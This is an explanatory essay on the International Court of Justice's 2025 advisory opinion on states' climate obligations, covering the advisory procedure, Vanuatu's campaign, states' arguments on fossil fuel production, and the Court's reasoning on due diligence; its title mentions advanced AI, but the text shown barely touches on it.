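# The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, fossil fuel producers, and the case for a similar opinion on advanced AI

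## Advisory opinions, state responsibility and the gap around fossil fuel production

The International Court of Justice is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. Its fifteen judges decide lawsuits between states and answer legal questions from UN bodies. On 23 July 2025 the Court answered one such question in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (the Opinion). It advised, among other things, that a state which fails to take appropriate action to protect the climate may be breaking international law, and it gave fossil fuel production and the granting of exploration licences as examples of how a state might fail (para. 427). The full text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), document A/79/979.

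No coal, oil or gas producer was a defendant in those proceedings, and the Opinion binds none of them. It can still matter to them because of how the advisory procedure works and a few basic rules about when a state breaks the law. The same rules would apply to a request about any other danger, including advanced AI.

### Lawsuits and questions

A lawsuit before the Court is called a contentious case. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that sets out the Court's powers, only states can be parties to one (Article 34), and only if they have accepted the Court's jurisdiction (Article 36). They can accept it by referring a dispute to the Court together, by joining a treaty that sends disputes there, or by declaring in advance that they accept it for legal disputes with any state that has made the same declaration. A small island state can therefore sue a large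 oil exporter only if the exporter has accepted the Court's jurisdiction in one of these ways.

If the case goes ahead, it ends in a final judgment that binds only the parties, and only for that case (Articles 59 and 60). Chapter XIV of the United Nations Charter obliges UN members to comply. If the losing state does not, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which can take measures if it sees fit (Article 94). According to an older speech on the International Court of Justice's website, contentious cases had made up over 80 per cent of the docket.

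Advisory proceedings begin when an authorised UN body sends the Court a legal question in writing (Article 65 of the Statute), and they have no claimant or defendant. Article 96 of the Charter lets the General Assembly and the Security Council ask about any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, need the General Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about legal questions arising within the scope of their activities. *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure*, an undated information sheet consulted in the Israel Democracy Institute's copy, says that five organs and 16 agencies can request opinions and that about 60 per cent of opinions have come from General Assembly requests.

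States and individuals cannot request an advisory opinion themselves, as a Swiss government factsheet notes. The scholarly article *Lawmaking through advisory opinions* traces this to a wish to keep the court's advisory role separate from its role in deciding disputes, because states that could ask directly might seek an opinion instead of suing each other. A government that wants an opinion must persuade an authorised body to request it, as Vanuatu did with General Assembly resolution 77/276.

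Once a request arrives, the procedure looks more like a public consultation than a trial. The International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023) describes the steps. The Registrar, who runs the Court's administration, notifies every state entitled to appear. The Court then decides which states and international organisations are likely to have useful information and sets a deadline for their written statements. It may let those that file statements comment on one another's, and it may hold hearings. The judges then deliberate in private and deliver the opinion in open court. Non-governmental organisations may send in unsolicited papers, but these stay outside the case file, and states can cite them only as they would cite any other publication.

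The climate proceedings took 27 months. According to the Opinion, the Court received the request on 17 April 2023 (para. 1), moved the deadline for written statements from October 2023 to March 2024 (paras 3, 8 and 13), and heard two weeks of oral argument in December 2024 (para. 35). It allowed both the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries and the Alliance of Small Island States to participate (paras 9 and 14). Saudi Arabia and Kuwait filed statements (para. 17), so oil producers could present their views even though none of them was being sued.

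### Whether the Court can answer, and whether it should

Before it answers, the Court checks whether it has jurisdiction and then whether it has any reason to refuse (para. 37).

The Court has jurisdiction only over a "legal question", a requirement that is easy to meet. The General Assembly had asked what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gases of human origin, and what legal consequences follow for states whose acts and omissions have caused significant harm. The Court found in one sentence that these were legal questions (para. 40). Unclear drafting would not have stopped it, because it can interpret a vague question (para. 41). The Swiss government adds that a question does not lose its legal character because it has political implications. Wording still matters, and "Should states stop mining coal?" would probably have fared worse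 because it concerns what governments ought to do rather than what the law requires of them.

The second test concerns discretion. Article 65 provides that the Court "may" give an opinion, and the Court reads that word as a power to decline even where it has jurisdiction (para. 44). This power protects its integrity as a court. Opponents of a request seldom succeed on this ground, because the Court regards answering requests as its contribution to the work of the United Nations and holds that only "compelling reasons" can justify a refusal (paras 45–46). In 2025 it found none (para. 49). It noted that 132 member states had co-sponsored the resolution and that the General Assembly had adopted it without a vote (para. 47). Such support makes a refusal harder to defend, but the Opinion does not require it.

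One participant feared that the Court would be legislating if it answered. The Court replied by quoting its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which said that it "states the existing law and does not legislate", even if it must sometimes specify the law's scope and note its general trend (para. 48). That qualification leaves the judges a good deal of room, because holding that an old rule covers a new danger counts as specifying the rule's scope, though a government that dislikes the result will call it legislation.

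The Court also limited its opinion to obligations that already exist, since a court cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down" (para. 100). It did not decide whether any particular state had broken those obligations, because that takes a separate assessment of each state's conduct (paras 106 and 108).

### What "non-binding" means

No state has to obey an advisory opinion, and even the body that requested it may decide what, if anything, to do with the answer. The duty to comply under Article 94 of the Charter, which allows recourse to the Security Council, applies only to states that were parties to a case. However, the Swiss government notes that although the opinion does not directly bind states, the international law it interprets does. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), a comment from the London policy institute, makes the same point about the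 climate proceedings. The Paris Agreement on climate change would bind its parties even without the Opinion, which gives them, and everyone who argues with them, an authoritative reading of the obligations they had already accepted.

An advisory opinion is also closer in legal effect to a binding judgment than it looks. A judgment binds the states that were parties to the case. For every other state it is only evidence of what the law is, and Article 38 of the International Court of Justice's Statute classes judicial decisions as a subsidiary means of determining the law. The Court uses its own advisory opinions in much the same way. In its 2025 opinion (para. 134), it held that the duty to prevent environmental harm extends beyond the simple case of one country polluting its neighbour, relying on its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, which was also non-binding.

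A government can still argue that the judges misread the law, but if it later faces a contentious case on the same point, it will have to make that argument to the same Court. Vanuatu's campaign page, *Why ICJ*, says advisory opinions have "great legal weight and moral authority". Campaigners have an incentive to put it so strongly, and advisory opinions are slow to influence unwilling governments. Chatham House considers the Opinion consequential but did not expect early compliance from the United States.

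### A mill on a shared river

The law the Court interpreted is easier to understand through a smaller dispute. Suppose a paper mill a few kilometres upstream of a border discharges waste into a river. The waste kills the fish, and a town in the next country can no longer drink the water.

The downstream country would look first for a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it. The two neighbours might have one for the river that requires each to notify the other before permitting a new mill. If they have none, customary international law still applies. It consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. One of these rules is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court applied it in 2010, in Argentina's case against Uruguay over pulp mills on the River Uruguay. The Court wrote then, and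 repeats in the Opinion, that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to the environment of another state (para. 132).

The duty concerns a state's conduct, and the standard is due diligence. The state must do what it reasonably can to prevent the harm, and it may have met the standard even if the harm occurs (para. 135). If the upstream government set discharge limits, inspected the mill and shut it when the readings were bad, and a freak accident still poisoned the river, it has probably done enough. It probably has not if it set the same limits but never sent an inspector, because due diligence includes vigilance in enforcing the rules (para. 138).

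A government that falls short commits an internationally wrongful act. Such an act requires both a breach of an international obligation and attribution, which means that the law treats the act or omission as the state's own. Private ownership of the mill does not prevent attribution. The ministry that issued the permit is an organ of the state, so its actions count as the state's conduct (para. 427). The state is also responsible for its own failure to regulate the company, so nobody has to show that the company acted on the state's behalf (para. 428). The downstream country can then demand that the state end the breach (cessation) and redress the damage (reparation).

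This scheme is harder to apply to climate change. Millions of sources emit into one atmosphere, and every state both contributes to the harm and suffers from it, though to very different degrees (para. 421). Fossil fuels add a further difficulty because the country that extracts the fuel is often not the one that burns it.

### Where the treaties count emissions

It is settled in international climate law that carbon dioxide emissions are counted against the country where they are released. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, requires its parties to publish national inventories of their emissions by source (para. 201). The Convention defines a source as a process or activity that releases a greenhouse gas into the atmosphere (para. 200). For most of the carbon in coal, that process is combustion in a power station.

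The detailed rules come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006), part of its inventory guidelines, sets out the principle that a country counts emissions within its territory and in the offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Carbon dioxide from a car counts toward the total of the country where the driver bought the fuel. Countries report emissions from fuel for international shipping and aviation separately, and no country includes them in its total.

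A country that exports fossil fuels can report lower emissions while the fuel it extracts releases more. For example, a country might burn enough coal at home to release 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and export coal that releases another 100 million tonnes abroad. Its inventory would show the 10 million, plus any emissions from the mining itself. If it halved its own coal use and doubled its exports, the 10 million would fall to 5 million, but the carbon dioxide from all the coal it mined would rise from 110 million tonnes to 205 million, 200 million of it from exports. Emissions from exported fuel are part of what lawyers call downstream emissions, the gases released when someone burns the fuel after extraction.

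The rule makes sense because it counts each tonne once and assigns it to the government that can regulate the power station. But it also drew attention away from fossil fuel extraction. Each party to the Paris Agreement must submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and a government that measures its plan against its national inventory can leave out the fuel it exports. Van Asselt and Rao, two climate law scholars at Cambridge, point out that neither the climate treaties nor the parties' more recent decisions on fossil fuels set out obligations for producing states. An exporter could therefore submit everything the treaties require and face few legal questions about extraction.

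Governments did not agree on whether any other law filled the gap. At the end of the hearings in December 2024, Judge Sarah Cleveland asked the participants what specific obligations, if any, international law places on states where fossil fuels are produced. Van Asselt and Rao sort the replies into three rough camps. Several major producers said there were no specific obligations. Small island states and other vulnerable countries said there were, and that some states had already breached them. Some European and Latin American governments accepted the need to move away from fossil fuels but wanted each country to choose its own route and timetable.

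A finding that the duty to prevent harm covers production would therefore let courts examine a new kind of decision, the licence to extract. Emissions build up over decades from many sources, which the Court accepts can make it harder to establish how much harm one state's breach has caused (para. 430). A licence is a single decision by one ministry, made on a known date about a known deposit, and it corresponds to the permit for the mill. If due diligence applies to it, a court can ask what the ministry knew and assessed before signing, wherever the fuel will burn. Because the duty is customary, it applies both to producers that stay outside the climate treaties (para. 409) and to those that leave, a point Chatham House makes about the United States and its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

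## How Vanuatu's campaign brought the question to the Court

Palau tried in 2011 to have the General Assembly request an opinion on climate change but could not gather enough support. Vanuatu took up the idea ten years later, at the urging of a group of law students, and the General Assembly adopted the request without a vote in March 2023. By then, governments had become more impatient with climate negotiations. Vanuatu's coalition was also larger than Palau's, and its question was harder to answer narrowly.

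### Palau's attempt

On 22 September 2011, Palau's president, Johnson Toribiong, told the General Assembly that his country and the Marshall Islands would call on it to urgently seek an opinion from the Court. The opinion would address states' responsibility to ensure that greenhouse gases from activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage other states (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2011). *Inside the System, Outside the Box* (Beck and Burleson, 2014) presents the plan as a way to bypass the UN climate negotiations and eventually jump-start them. Stuart Beck was Palau's ambassador to the United Nations when Toribiong spoke.

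According to a news report that Beck and Burleson quote, 33 countries supported the proposal by November 2012, including Germany, Ireland and Switzerland. That was about a sixth of the UN's members. The report also said island governments feared that the United States and China would cut their foreign aid in retaliation. This fear could plausibly explain why the coalition was small, but the only evidence for it here is one news story. Axios' *What an International Court of Justice climate ruling could do* (2023) says only that the effort "failed to gain enough traction".

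Palau's question was also legally risky because it relied heavily on the rule against damaging other states. Saudi Arabia (2024) later told the Court that this rule applies only where one state clearly harms a neighbour, and does not cover emissions that accumulate in the global atmosphere. If the judges had accepted that argument when answering Palau's question, the question would have left them little else to address.

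### The students and the sponsoring states

The next attempt began in 2019, when law students from Vanuatu and other Pacific countries founded Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change. They wanted the Court to answer a question that would "develop international law", as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2024), a partisan outlet. They needed a government to take the idea to the United Nations, and in 2021 they lobbied Vanuatu's, which announced that September that it would seek an advisory opinion. In its written comments to the Court, Vanuatu (2024) credits the students with starting the global campaign.

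Vanuatu could put a proposal before the General Assembly, but alone it had no more influence there than Palau. It therefore formed a core group of states from different regions, which made the request harder to dismiss as a Pacific grievance. On 30 November 2022 it announced that it had formally put its request to the other UN members, according to Table.Media's *Vanuatu submits climate questions to UN court* (2022). The group negotiated a draft internally, then held several rounds of informal consultations with the wider membership, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation. The sponsors submitted the draft on 1 March 2023, and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 March as resolution 77/276.

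Timing helped Vanuatu's campaign, because in 2011 governments could still hope that a new climate treaty would solve the problem, whereas by 2023 they had the Paris Agreement and could measure how far their plans fell short of it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–13 December 2024* (2024) calls dissatisfaction with the pace of negotiations the central motive for the request, and reports that existing national plans would lead to 3°C of warming, against a goal of 1.5°C.

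### How the sponsors worded the questions

The resolution contains two questions (Opinion, para. 1). Question (a) is what states must do to protect the climate and the wider environment from human greenhouse gas emissions, for other states and for present and future generations. Question (b) is what the legal consequences are for states that "by their acts and omissions, have caused significant harm". It mentions two groups of victims, which are especially vulnerable states (in particular small island developing states) and peoples and individuals of present and future generations.

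The questions name no state, so a government could co-sponsor the resolution without accusing anyone, and a large emitter could not easily complain that the Court was trying it without its consent. But question (b) covers only states that have caused significant harm, and emissions records show which states are the main candidates. Vanuatu used such records in its pleadings to identify individual states and groups of states. It also relied on the Court's 1996 nuclear weapons opinion to insist that the judges could answer in the abstract if they preferred.

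The General Assembly asked the Court about existing law, although the students had hoped to develop the law. A request for new rules would have given the Court a reason to refuse. Some participants still objected that the judges were being asked to legislate. Vanuatu replied that the General Assembly had listed binding rules and instruments and asked only what obligations and consequences follow from them. Calling them all binding was a slight overstatement, because the list includes the rights recognised in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty.

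Six of the ten entries on that list are treaties: the UN Charter, two human rights covenants, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the Paris Agreement and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The other four are the rights in the Universal Declaration, the duty of due diligence, the principle of preventing significant environmental harm, and the duty to protect the marine environment. The sponsors had good reason to make the list long, because if the judges decided that the climate treaties required little of a particular state, they would still have to consider whether human rights law, the law of the sea or customary international law required more.

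The sponsors separated obligations from consequences as a precaution based on an earlier case. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, the Court observed that when the General Assembly and the Security Council had wanted advice on legal consequences, they had expressly asked for it. Vanuatu explains that the sponsors wrote "legal consequences" into question (b) with that passage in mind. Separating the questions also allowed judges who disagreed about compensation to agree on what states have to do.

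### What the sponsors gave up

Vanuatu describes "intense negotiations on the specific wording". What the sponsors conceded can only be inferred from the final text. Most strikingly, the resolution does not mention coal, oil, gas or fossil fuels, even in its long preamble. Governments had agreed on such language before. The United States (2024) noted in its replies to the judges that the parties to the Paris Agreement had called in November 2021 for a phase-out of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. The resolution refers instead to "emissions", a safer word that probably made it easier for producing states to tolerate. That wording also allowed Saudi Arabia and the Russian Federation (2024) to argue before the Court that the General Assembly had not asked about fossil fuel production.

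Question (b) also cautiously avoids the words "breach", "reparation" and "compensation". The United Kingdom therefore argued in its *Written Replies to Questions* (2024) that the question was not about state responsibility, the body of law that governs what a state owes after a breach. The Court disagreed and held that the consequences in question arise when a state breaches the obligations identified under question (a) (paras 101–111).

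The sponsors kept "legal consequences" and the references to small island states and future generations in the request. They also gained 132 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of the UN's members, and adoption by consensus. A producer that disliked the request did not have to vote for it, only to refrain from calling for a vote, and could contest the substance later in The Hague. Consensus still helped Vanuatu, which argued that nobody could claim in good faith that the text failed to express what the General Assembly wanted to know. By Vanuatu's count, none of the 91 written statements disputed the Court's jurisdiction, although Iran offered reasons for declining to answer. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution, which Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes as closely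 tracking the Opinion's language.

### The written and oral proceedings

Participation was the highest of any advisory proceeding in the Court's history. Climate Case Chart gives the totals for the written rounds, and IISD's *ICJ Publishes Replies to Judges' Questions in Advisory Climate Proceedings* gives those for the hearings and replies.

| Stage | Date or deadline | Participation |
|---|---|---|
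| Written statements | 22 March 2024 | 91 |
| Comments on other participants' statements | 15 August 2024 | 62 |
| Hearings | 2–13 December 2024 | 96 states and 11 international organisations |
| Written replies to judges' questions | 20 December 2024 | 65 |

The President of the Court extended the deadlines three times (paras 8, 13 and 22). Most of the requests for more time came from states and organisations that wanted the opinion, including Vanuatu, Kiribati and Nauru (paras 7, 12 and 21). Many participants had never appeared before the Court, and a small government needs time to prepare a case of this size.

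### Whether the climate treaties are the whole of the law

The main dispute was over which law applied. According to IDDRI, a French policy institute, one group of countries, mostly with economies highly dependent on fossil fuels, regarded the Paris Agreement as *lex specialis*, a specialised rule that displaces general rules on the same subject. Under the Agreement, each country determines its own contribution, so if only the climate treaties applied, a state that had submitted its climate plan and pursued it in good faith would have few further obligations.

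Saudi Arabia took this position in full, arguing that the climate treaties depart from any customary duty that might otherwise have applied between their parties. It agreed with Kuwait that the Court had accepted in earlier cases that a treaty can do this. It added that the climate treaties have their own procedures for non-compliance.

The United States made a more moderate argument with a similar practical result. Margaret Taylor, the State Department's legal adviser, called the UN climate regime the "clearest, most specific, and the most current expression" of what states had agreed to, TerraDaily reported. The United States argued that any other duty the Court found should be interpreted consistently with that regime. Customary law would then still exist but would require little beyond the treaties.

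Other large emitters also defended the treaties, for reasons less related to oil exports. Climate Home News' *Big emitters accused of hiding behind climate treaties in international hearing* reports that Australia called them "central instruments" for cooperation and that China asked the Court to avoid fragmenting climate law. Germany, which had supported Palau's attempt, warned that upsetting the balance in the Paris Agreement could make states less willing to take part in political processes.

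Nauru (2024) answered that the treaties neither displace nor limit general international law, including the duty to prevent harm across borders. To protect this position, Fiji, Kiribati, Nauru, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu had declared when they joined the UN Framework Convention in the 1990s that nothing in it derogated from principles of general international law. Several Pacific states made similar declarations about the Paris Agreement. The United Kingdom considered the declarations unhelpful to the Court because they identified no particular customary rule. That objection is fair if the aim is to prove what customary law requires, but it is less persuasive as a reply to Nauru's point that the treaties had not replaced whatever general law already existed.

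Vanuatu also had an answer for governments worried about negotiations. The Court had heard the same objection about nuclear disarmament in 1996 and gave its opinion anyway. In 2019 it advised that the United Kingdom had to end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago as rapidly as possible, although some participants had argued that the timetable should be left to bilateral talks with Mauritius. These precedents show that negotiations do not prevent the Court from giving an opinion, though they do not show that Germany's political prediction was wrong.

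The island states then had to explain why the conduct of large emitters was unlawful. Vanuatu opened the hearings with the Melanesian Spearhead Group, an organisation of Melanesian countries. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), they argued that the risks had been known since the 1960s, that global emissions had risen by more than 50 per cent since the 1990s, and that a handful of readily identifiable countries had produced the vast majority of them. Inside Climate News' *International Court of Justice Hears Climate Pleas* reported that Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate envoy, quoted a 1965 statement by US President Lyndon Johnson about rising carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels. The date mattered because due diligence depends partly on what a government knew, so a state warned in 1965 has less excuse for what it allowed in 1995.

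Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (2024) described decades of emissions by certain states as a "composite act". In the law of state responsibility, this means a series of acts or omissions that is wrongful together, even if no single one would be. The argument was meant to address the problem that emissions from one power station or one year may look too small to count as a breach.

Palau returned to the rule it had relied on in 2011. Its minister of state, Gustav Aitaro, told the judges that every independent nation must ensure activities it allows on its territory do not significantly harm others, according to Global Issues' *No State Is Truly Independent if It Suffers Significant Injury Without Consequence* (2024). The word "allows" matters for fossil fuel producers because a government allows extraction when it grants a licence.

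### Judge Cleveland's question about producers

On 13 December, at the end of the last hearing, four judges asked the participants questions. Sarah Cleveland, the Court's American judge, asked what "specific obligations", if any, apply to states "within whose jurisdiction fossil fuels are produced". Her full question, printed in van Asselt and Rao's *ICJ Advisory Opinion Fossil Fuel Feuds in The Hague*, also mentions subsidies.

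The question raised a subject that the resolution had left out. Her reference to jurisdiction meant that it also covered production by private companies. However, the word "specific" made it easy for governments to answer no, because they could deny that any rule singled out producers without denying that a general duty might apply to them. Participants had one week to reply, and the Court did not plan to take written comments on the replies.

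Saudi Arabia objected to the question, which it considered beyond the Court's jurisdiction in these proceedings. It also argued that producers have no specific obligations, because the climate treaties make each state responsible for emissions on its own territory, whether or not it extracts fuel. The UN Framework Convention mentions fossil fuel production only out of concern for countries that depend on it economically. Saudi Arabia added that a producer cannot control what happens to its fuel after sale, since a buyer might burn it inefficiently, capture the emissions or turn it into plastic. This is true, but a government decides whether to permit extraction, and it can estimate how much of the fuel its customers will burn.

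Russia replied that there is "no direct legal link" between producing fossil fuels and the duty to protect the climate. It saw no reason why a state that extracts fuel should owe more than one that buys it to manufacture goods. It also argued that a state able to meet its climate goals by other means, such as forestry, need not restrict extraction. This argument favours exporters because, under territorial accounting rules, an exporter's forests have to offset only the emissions in its own inventory, and emissions from the fuel it exports are counted in another state's.

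The United States gave the most careful of the negative answers. It said that the climate treaties prescribe no particular measures, and that the same would be true of any customary duty to prevent harm. It argued that due diligence depends on context and leaves governments a wide choice of means, so nobody can set general requirements for producers in advance. It concluded that no specific obligations exist for fossil fuel production or subsidies. But the duty could still apply to production. If diligence depends on context, a court could find that a government had failed to exercise it when it approved a particular oil field.

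The European Union (2024) focused on subsidies. It found no specific legal obligation concerning them "at this stage", but considered the general duties under the Paris Agreement relevant. It named phasing out production subsidies as a measure governments might consider, and added that the European Commission's policy is not to authorise state aid for producing fossil fuels.

The United Kingdom, itself an oil and gas producer, went further and said that the Paris Agreement does contain specific requirements for producing states. Its argument had three steps:

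1. In 2023 the parties completed their first global stocktake, a review of collective progress. In the resulting decision they called on one another to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems and to phase out inefficient subsidies.
2. Article 4(9) of the Paris Agreement requires each party to submit climate plans informed by the outcome of the stocktake.
3. A producer therefore has to take those calls into account when it prepares its plan.

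Saudi Arabia and Russia rejected this use of the stocktake, saying that such decisions are not legally binding. Saudi Arabia also noted that "calls on" is the language of encouragement. The United Kingdom's argument does not require the decision itself to be binding, because the obligation comes from the treaty. But a duty to be informed by something is weaker than a duty to follow it, so a government could consider the call to move away from fossil fuels, explain why it was keeping its oil fields open, and claim to have complied.

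Many vulnerable countries also replied to Cleveland, and the International Court of Justice published answers from Palau, Samoa, Saint Lucia and the Philippines, among others. According to Saudi Arabia's reply, the states that did see obligations on producers reasoned that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent serious harm from its territory, so due diligence may require it to stop producing fossil fuels. *Daily Debrief 13 December 2024* (2024), an account by youth campaigners, reports that the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law had made a related argument at the hearings, asking the Court to clarify that the duties to end a breach and not repeat it require a "deep, rapid, and sustained transition away from fossil fuels".

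This was a much larger claim than the United Kingdom's, because a duty of cessation could require a government to stop issuing licences, while a duty to consider fossil fuels in a climate plan leaves that decision to the government. The judges had received both claims when they began deliberating, and they later referred to the replies in deciding that the General Assembly's request covered production as well as consumption.

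## How the Court derived a duty to prevent climate harm

The Court delivered the Opinion seven months after the hearings, and the judges were unanimous. According to Courtoy, in *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague*, only four of the Court's 28 earlier advisory opinions were unanimous on every point. Before the judges could say what general international law requires of states, they had to decide whether it applied to climate change at all, which was the main dispute at the hearings.

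### Why the climate treaties do not displace other law

The Court answered Saudi Arabia and its allies that a specialised rule does not automatically displace a general one. Sometimes it does, and sometimes it only elaborates the general rule, which continues to apply (para. 166). To decide between the two, the Court used a test from the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law. Under this test, a specialised rule displaces a general rule on the same subject only if the two are actually inconsistent or there is a discernible intention that one should exclude the other (para. 167).

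The Court found no inconsistency between the climate treaties and other rules of international law, and noted that the preambles of the UN Framework Convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules and principles (para. 168). It also found no intention to exclude those rules. The large emitters' best argument was that the treaties are a delicate compromise that an extra duty would upset. The Court accepted that the parties had negotiated carefully, but this counted against the argument, because states that knew about those rules could have excluded them and did not (para. 170).

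Silence is fairly weak evidence, because a government that never thought customary law covered emissions would have seen no need to exclude it. But the island states had raised the point in their declarations, so the other parties had notice of it.

About 80 per cent of participants wanted the Court to look beyond the climate treaties, as it did, and about 12 per cent opposed this. These figures come from *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change* (Burri, 2025), for which a team at the University of St. Gallen coded more than 10,000 pages of submissions. The states that lost, however, contain about half the world's population, and Burri concludes that the Court took a majoritarian approach to making law. That criticism is less damaging here, where the Court was interpreting treaties, than for customary law, which depends on what states generally accept.

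The Court drew on the climate treaties, the UN Charter, the law of the sea, human rights law, the treaties on ozone, biodiversity and desertification, and the customary duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to co-operate (para. 172). It left out the "polluter pays" principle, which appears in none of the climate treaties and which states have not accepted as applying directly between them (para. 160).

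### From a smelter to the atmosphere

The duty to prevent harm began with a dispute between Canada and the United States over fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, which had damaged land across the border. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the case was serious and there was clear and convincing evidence of the injury (para. 272).

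The Court gave the idea a more general form in 1949, in a case about British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court applied this duty to the environment and extended it to areas beyond any state's control. In the 2010 pulp mills case, it said the duty requires a state to use all the means at its disposal (para. 272).

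The Court used the 1996 opinion to reject Saudi Arabia's argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm (paras 133–134). If the duty protects areas beyond national control, it also protects the climate system. The Court later called the climate system "an integral and vitally important part of the environment", which states must protect for present and future generations (para. 273).

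The Court's argument is short for such a large conclusion. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, welcomes the result but points out that all the Court's earlier judgments on the duty concerned harm across a border. Extending it to the climate therefore depends heavily on one sentence from 1996, and in this passage the Court cites no separate evidence of how states treat greenhouse gases. It does have the participants' statements, in which they generally agreed that the duty exists and most said that it applies to climate change (paras 132–133). These statements are reasonable support for a customary rule, although those who disagreed included some of the states whose conduct matters most.

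### When a risk is serious enough

In the Trail Smelter case the damage had already happened, but under the modern duty a state must act once there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred (para. 274). The required standard of care depends on the probability and seriousness of the harm together, and becomes more demanding as either increases (para. 275). A dam with a small chance of collapsing above a city may therefore call for more care than a factory that is almost certain to discolour a stream. The Court gave no formula for combining the two factors, but it said that states must consider long-term risks.

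Under the Opinion, a state can breach the duty without causing any damage. Brunnée regards this as an important clarification because some of the Court's earlier judgments, including the one on pulp mills, seemed to suggest that a state that skipped a required precaution broke the rule only if harm followed. Damage still matters to a claim for compensation.

The Court then had to decide whether states that contribute only a small share of emissions still have a duty to prevent harm. If fifty countries each produced 2 per cent of the emissions that are heating the planet, each could truthfully say that its own share makes little difference. If that were a defence, none of them would have a duty to prevent the harm. The Court held that a risk of significant harm can arise from the combined effect of many states' activities, even where it is difficult to identify any one state's share (para.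 276), and that an activity can trigger the duty even if it is insignificant on its own (para. 277). These holdings do not set how much each state must cut, but in Brunnée's view they dispose of the "drop in the ocean" argument.

The Court took its facts mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The participants agreed that these were the best available science (para. 74), so the judges did not have to choose between rival experts. According to the IPCC, human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming", and the planet's surface was 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900 (para. 79). Developed countries produced 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent (para. 80).

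The IPCC's reports showed that significant harm was already occurring (para. 278), which triggered the duty, and that the risk was beyond dispute, which raised the standard of care (paras 137–138). They are also relevant to what governments knew. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and about 42 per cent of all human emissions since industrialisation came between that year and 2019 (para. 149). The Court did not decide when the science became clear enough for the duty to apply to greenhouse gases, leaving that to future cases against particular states (para. 97).

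### What due diligence demands

Due diligence normally depends on a state's circumstances, so courts must assess it case by case. But the Court thought it could set a general standard for climate change, because the risk is well established and threatens every state (para. 137). It called that standard "stringent" (para. 138), a word it borrowed from the 2024 climate opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It then went through each element.

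A state must first have laws, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them, and it must be vigilant enough to make the system work (para. 281). For climate change, these rules must be designed to achieve "deep, rapid, and sustained reductions" in emissions, and they must cover private companies as well as public bodies (para. 282). Measures to adapt to a warmer climate also count toward meeting the duty, because they reduce the risk of harm.

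States must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, as far as their means allow, although a state that lacks the resources to obtain the science or act on it may not be at fault (para. 283). New knowledge can make the standard more demanding (para. 284). Where technology that would reduce the risk is readily available, the Court expects states to use it, taking account of its cost and any dangers it brings (para. 286).

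The standard also takes account of international rules that are not binding in themselves. Governments oversee the climate treaties at regular meetings called conferences of the parties. The decisions made there can help to show what a careful state would do, as can recommended technical norms (para. 287). Some conference decisions may also be evidence of customary law, if they reflect what states do and what they believe the law requires (para. 288). A court may therefore use a decision to judge the conduct of a government that agreed to it because it was "only political".

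The Court held developed countries to a more demanding standard, but it did not simply sort states into developed and developing. It expects more of a state as the state's economy and capacity grow, and limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption (para. 292). Burri takes this to mean that China, which the Court did not name, has a clear duty to reduce emissions.

Courtoy objects that the Court paid too little attention here to states' past emissions. The climate treaties recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", a principle under which a state's burden depends on its past emissions as well as its present means. Judges Sebutinde and Xue wrote separately that the Court had reduced this principle to an aid to interpretation. Courtoy adds that the Court considered only capabilities when it set the customary standard. This slightly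 overstates the problem, because the Court said that states must take the whole principle into account (para. 290). But its explanation is almost entirely about resources, so it gives little help in comparing two equally rich states when one has been burning coal for 150 years longer.

Precaution limits how long a government can wait for scientific certainty before acting. A state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" fails to exercise due diligence (para. 294). Where the threat is serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures (para. 293). Precaution matters less for the basic facts of climate change, which nobody before the Court disputed, than for dangers that scientists understand less well.

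States must also assess risks before they allow an activity. The Court had held in the pulp mills case that a state is not diligent if it fails to carry out an environmental impact assessment of a project that may cause significant harm across a border (para. 296). For greenhouse gases, a state may assess many kinds of activity together under a general procedure, but particularly significant projects need their own assessment, based on the best available science (para. 298). National law settles most of the detail. For fossil fuel projects, it is especially important how far the assessment must consider downstream emissions.

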